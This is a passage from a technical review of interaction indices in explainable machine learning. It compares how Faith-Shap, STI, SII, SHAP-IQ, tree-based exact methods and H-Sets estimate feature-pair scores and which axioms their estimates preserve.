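| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| STI | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap has a computational advantage here because its scores solve a regression problem, so every model output helps to estimate every score. Tsai and colleagues also used the lasso, a form of regression that penalises non-zero scores, which helps when few pairs interact. They estimated SII and STI with random orders of the features instead. With 15 features, one random order requires 121 model outputs to update all the STI pair scores. For SII, it requires 30 but updates only the 14 pairs that are adjacent in the order.

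The table compares combinations of an index and an algorithm, and it applies the same absolute error limit to indices whose scores can differ in size. It does not measure which index describes the model better.

Tsai and colleagues compared the methods qualitatively on film reviews. Faith-Shap, STI and SII identified similar pairs. Faith-Shap's strongest interactions included +0.818 for "never forgot" and −0.375 for "only good". Tsai and colleagues found the single-word scores from STI and SII less meaningful than Faith-Shap's. IH gave high scores to main effects and punctuation marks. These judgements come from Faith-Shap's developers, but they fit the theory, because the indices can agree closely on pairs and still divide the remaining credit differently.

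SHAP-IQ, a method by Fumagalli and colleagues, separates the index from the algorithm more cleanly. It works for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, provided the index's weights on discrete derivatives are known. It rewrites each score as a weighted sum of model outputs, so a single output can update the score of every pair. For a pair {i, j}, an output v(T) has a positive weight if T contains both features or neither, and a negative weight if it contains exactly one. SHAP-IQ evaluates all the very small and very large sets and samples from those in between.

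The experiments tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews and 50 images, each divided into 14 features, and on synthetic functions with 30 features. For SII and STI, SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than sampling random feature orders with the same number of model evaluations. For Faith-Shap, regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on the film reviews but less accurate on the synthetic functions. Each synthetic function was a sum of 50 pure interactions of random sizes, many of them too large for an order-2 regression to represent well.

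The largest budget in these tests was 16,384 outputs, one for each combination of 14 features, so exact calculation needs no more outputs than estimation at that budget. The synthetic functions are a harder test because the same budget covers only about 0.0015% of their combinations.

### Which axioms survive estimation

The axioms describe exact scores, so an estimate can violate an axiom that its index satisfies. The differences follow from how each estimator works. The linearity entries in this table assume that the user explains both models with the same random sets.

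| Estimator | Pair with a null feature | Linearity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders (SII, STI) | exactly 0 | yes | STI: yes; SII: after correcting the main effects |
| SHAP-IQ | 0 only on average | yes | STI: yes; SII: after correcting the main effects; Faith-Shap: no |
| Regression (Faith-Shap) | can differ from 0 | yes | yes |
| Regression with lasso (Faith-Shap) | can differ from 0 | no | yes |

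Estimates from random feature orders satisfy the null axiom because they average complete discrete derivatives, each of which is 0 if one of its features has no effect. SHAP-IQ samples outputs separately, so its sample may contain only one of the two outputs, with and without a null feature, that would cancel. Its estimate is correct on average, but any single run can produce a small false interaction.

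Regression has a similar problem. If some sets are overrepresented in the sample by chance, this has the same effect as fitting with the wrong weights, and a feature the model ignores can get a non-zero score. The lasso can remove many of these errors by setting small scores to 0, but it then no longer satisfies linearity. For example, if the penalty reduces the size of each score by 0.1, stopping at 0, two models with scores of 0.08 both get 0, while their sum gets 0.06.

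Completeness is the easiest axiom to satisfy. Tsai and colleagues impose it as a constraint on the regression. In the corrected version of SII, any error in a pair score is offset by an opposite error in the main effects, so the total stays correct however inaccurate the pair scores are.

### Exact scores for decision trees

Exact interaction scores for many features are possible mainly with decision trees, because each prediction path uses only a few of the features. Wettenstein and colleagues tested their eight-point method for SII on 12 models from four datasets. It calculated pair scores 3.8 to 58 times faster than the standard algorithm, TreeSHAP, wherever TreeSHAP finished within ten minutes. The advantage was less consistent on graphics processors, where the method was slower on 3 of 11 models. For interactions of six features, it was about 1,200 times faster than an earlier exact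 algorithm on the one model they tested.

Eight points are enough for an exact pair score if no path uses more than 17 different features. One of the models had paths with up to 48 features, which would need 24 points in theory, but Wettenstein and colleagues found no improvement beyond eight because the remaining error was already smaller than the computer's rounding error.

Rounding errors can also make a method violate completeness. In tests on increasingly deep trees trained on images of clothing, TreeSHAP's single-feature scores stopped adding up to the prediction beyond a depth of 32. TreeSHAP's formula is complete, but it subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, and the rounding errors accumulate. The eight-point method avoids those subtractions and stayed accurate.

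Faster algorithms of this kind could also compute STI and Faith-Shap. Both average the same polynomial as SII but with different weights, so the same eight values could provide their pair scores with almost no extra computation. All three would still use TreeSHAP's removal rule, which violates implementation invariance.

### Images and long texts

Images have far too many pixels for any of these exact methods. H-Sets, by Mehrotra and colleagues, instead scores groups of pixels, without using SII or another index in this family. They tested it on four image classifiers and two datasets, using 1,000 correctly classified images. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates of their values and records how far the classifier's accuracy falls.

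H-Sets had the highest faithfulness in all eight combinations. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it scored 0.26 to 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for Archipelago and 0.06 to 0.30 for Integrated Gradients. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, it beat Integrated Gradients by only 0.02 to 0.05. H-Sets violates linearity and discards negative interactions, so this is another case where a method with weaker guarantees scored highest.

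But the interactions may not have made the difference. H-Sets starts each group from the pixel that Integrated Gradients ranks highest. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels instead, H-Sets fell below plain Integrated Gradients on three of the four bird classifiers. But when they changed the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8, faithfulness stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 on the model they tested. They interpret this as robustness, but it would also be expected if the Hessian contributed little. Testing a version that groups pixels without the Hessian would help to show which explanation is right. ROAD measures the total effect of removing pixels, so its scores don't distinguish an interaction from a collection of strong main effects.

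With the default five groups, the method took 25 seconds to process one bird photograph on one of the classifiers, which is slow for routine use but not prohibitive.

Long texts raise a different difficulty because a 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 pairs of words, before counting larger groups. Sparse search methods, such as SPEX and ProxySPEX for large language models, assume that only a few groups matter. If such a search recovers the important Möbius coefficients, the formulas for SII, STI and Faith-Shap convert them into scores without running the model again. These scores satisfy the chosen index's axioms for the sparse approximation, but they add up to the language model's actual change in output only if the approximation is exact for both the full prompt and the blank one.

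For smaller inputs, the open-source library shapiq implements the main indices, several approximation algorithms and an exact algorithm for trees, as Oh notes. Researchers can therefore change only the index while keeping the model, the removal rule and the sampled outputs fixed. That would test the axioms much more directly than comparing IH with ArchDetect, especially on models with known interactions among three or more features, where the indices disagree.
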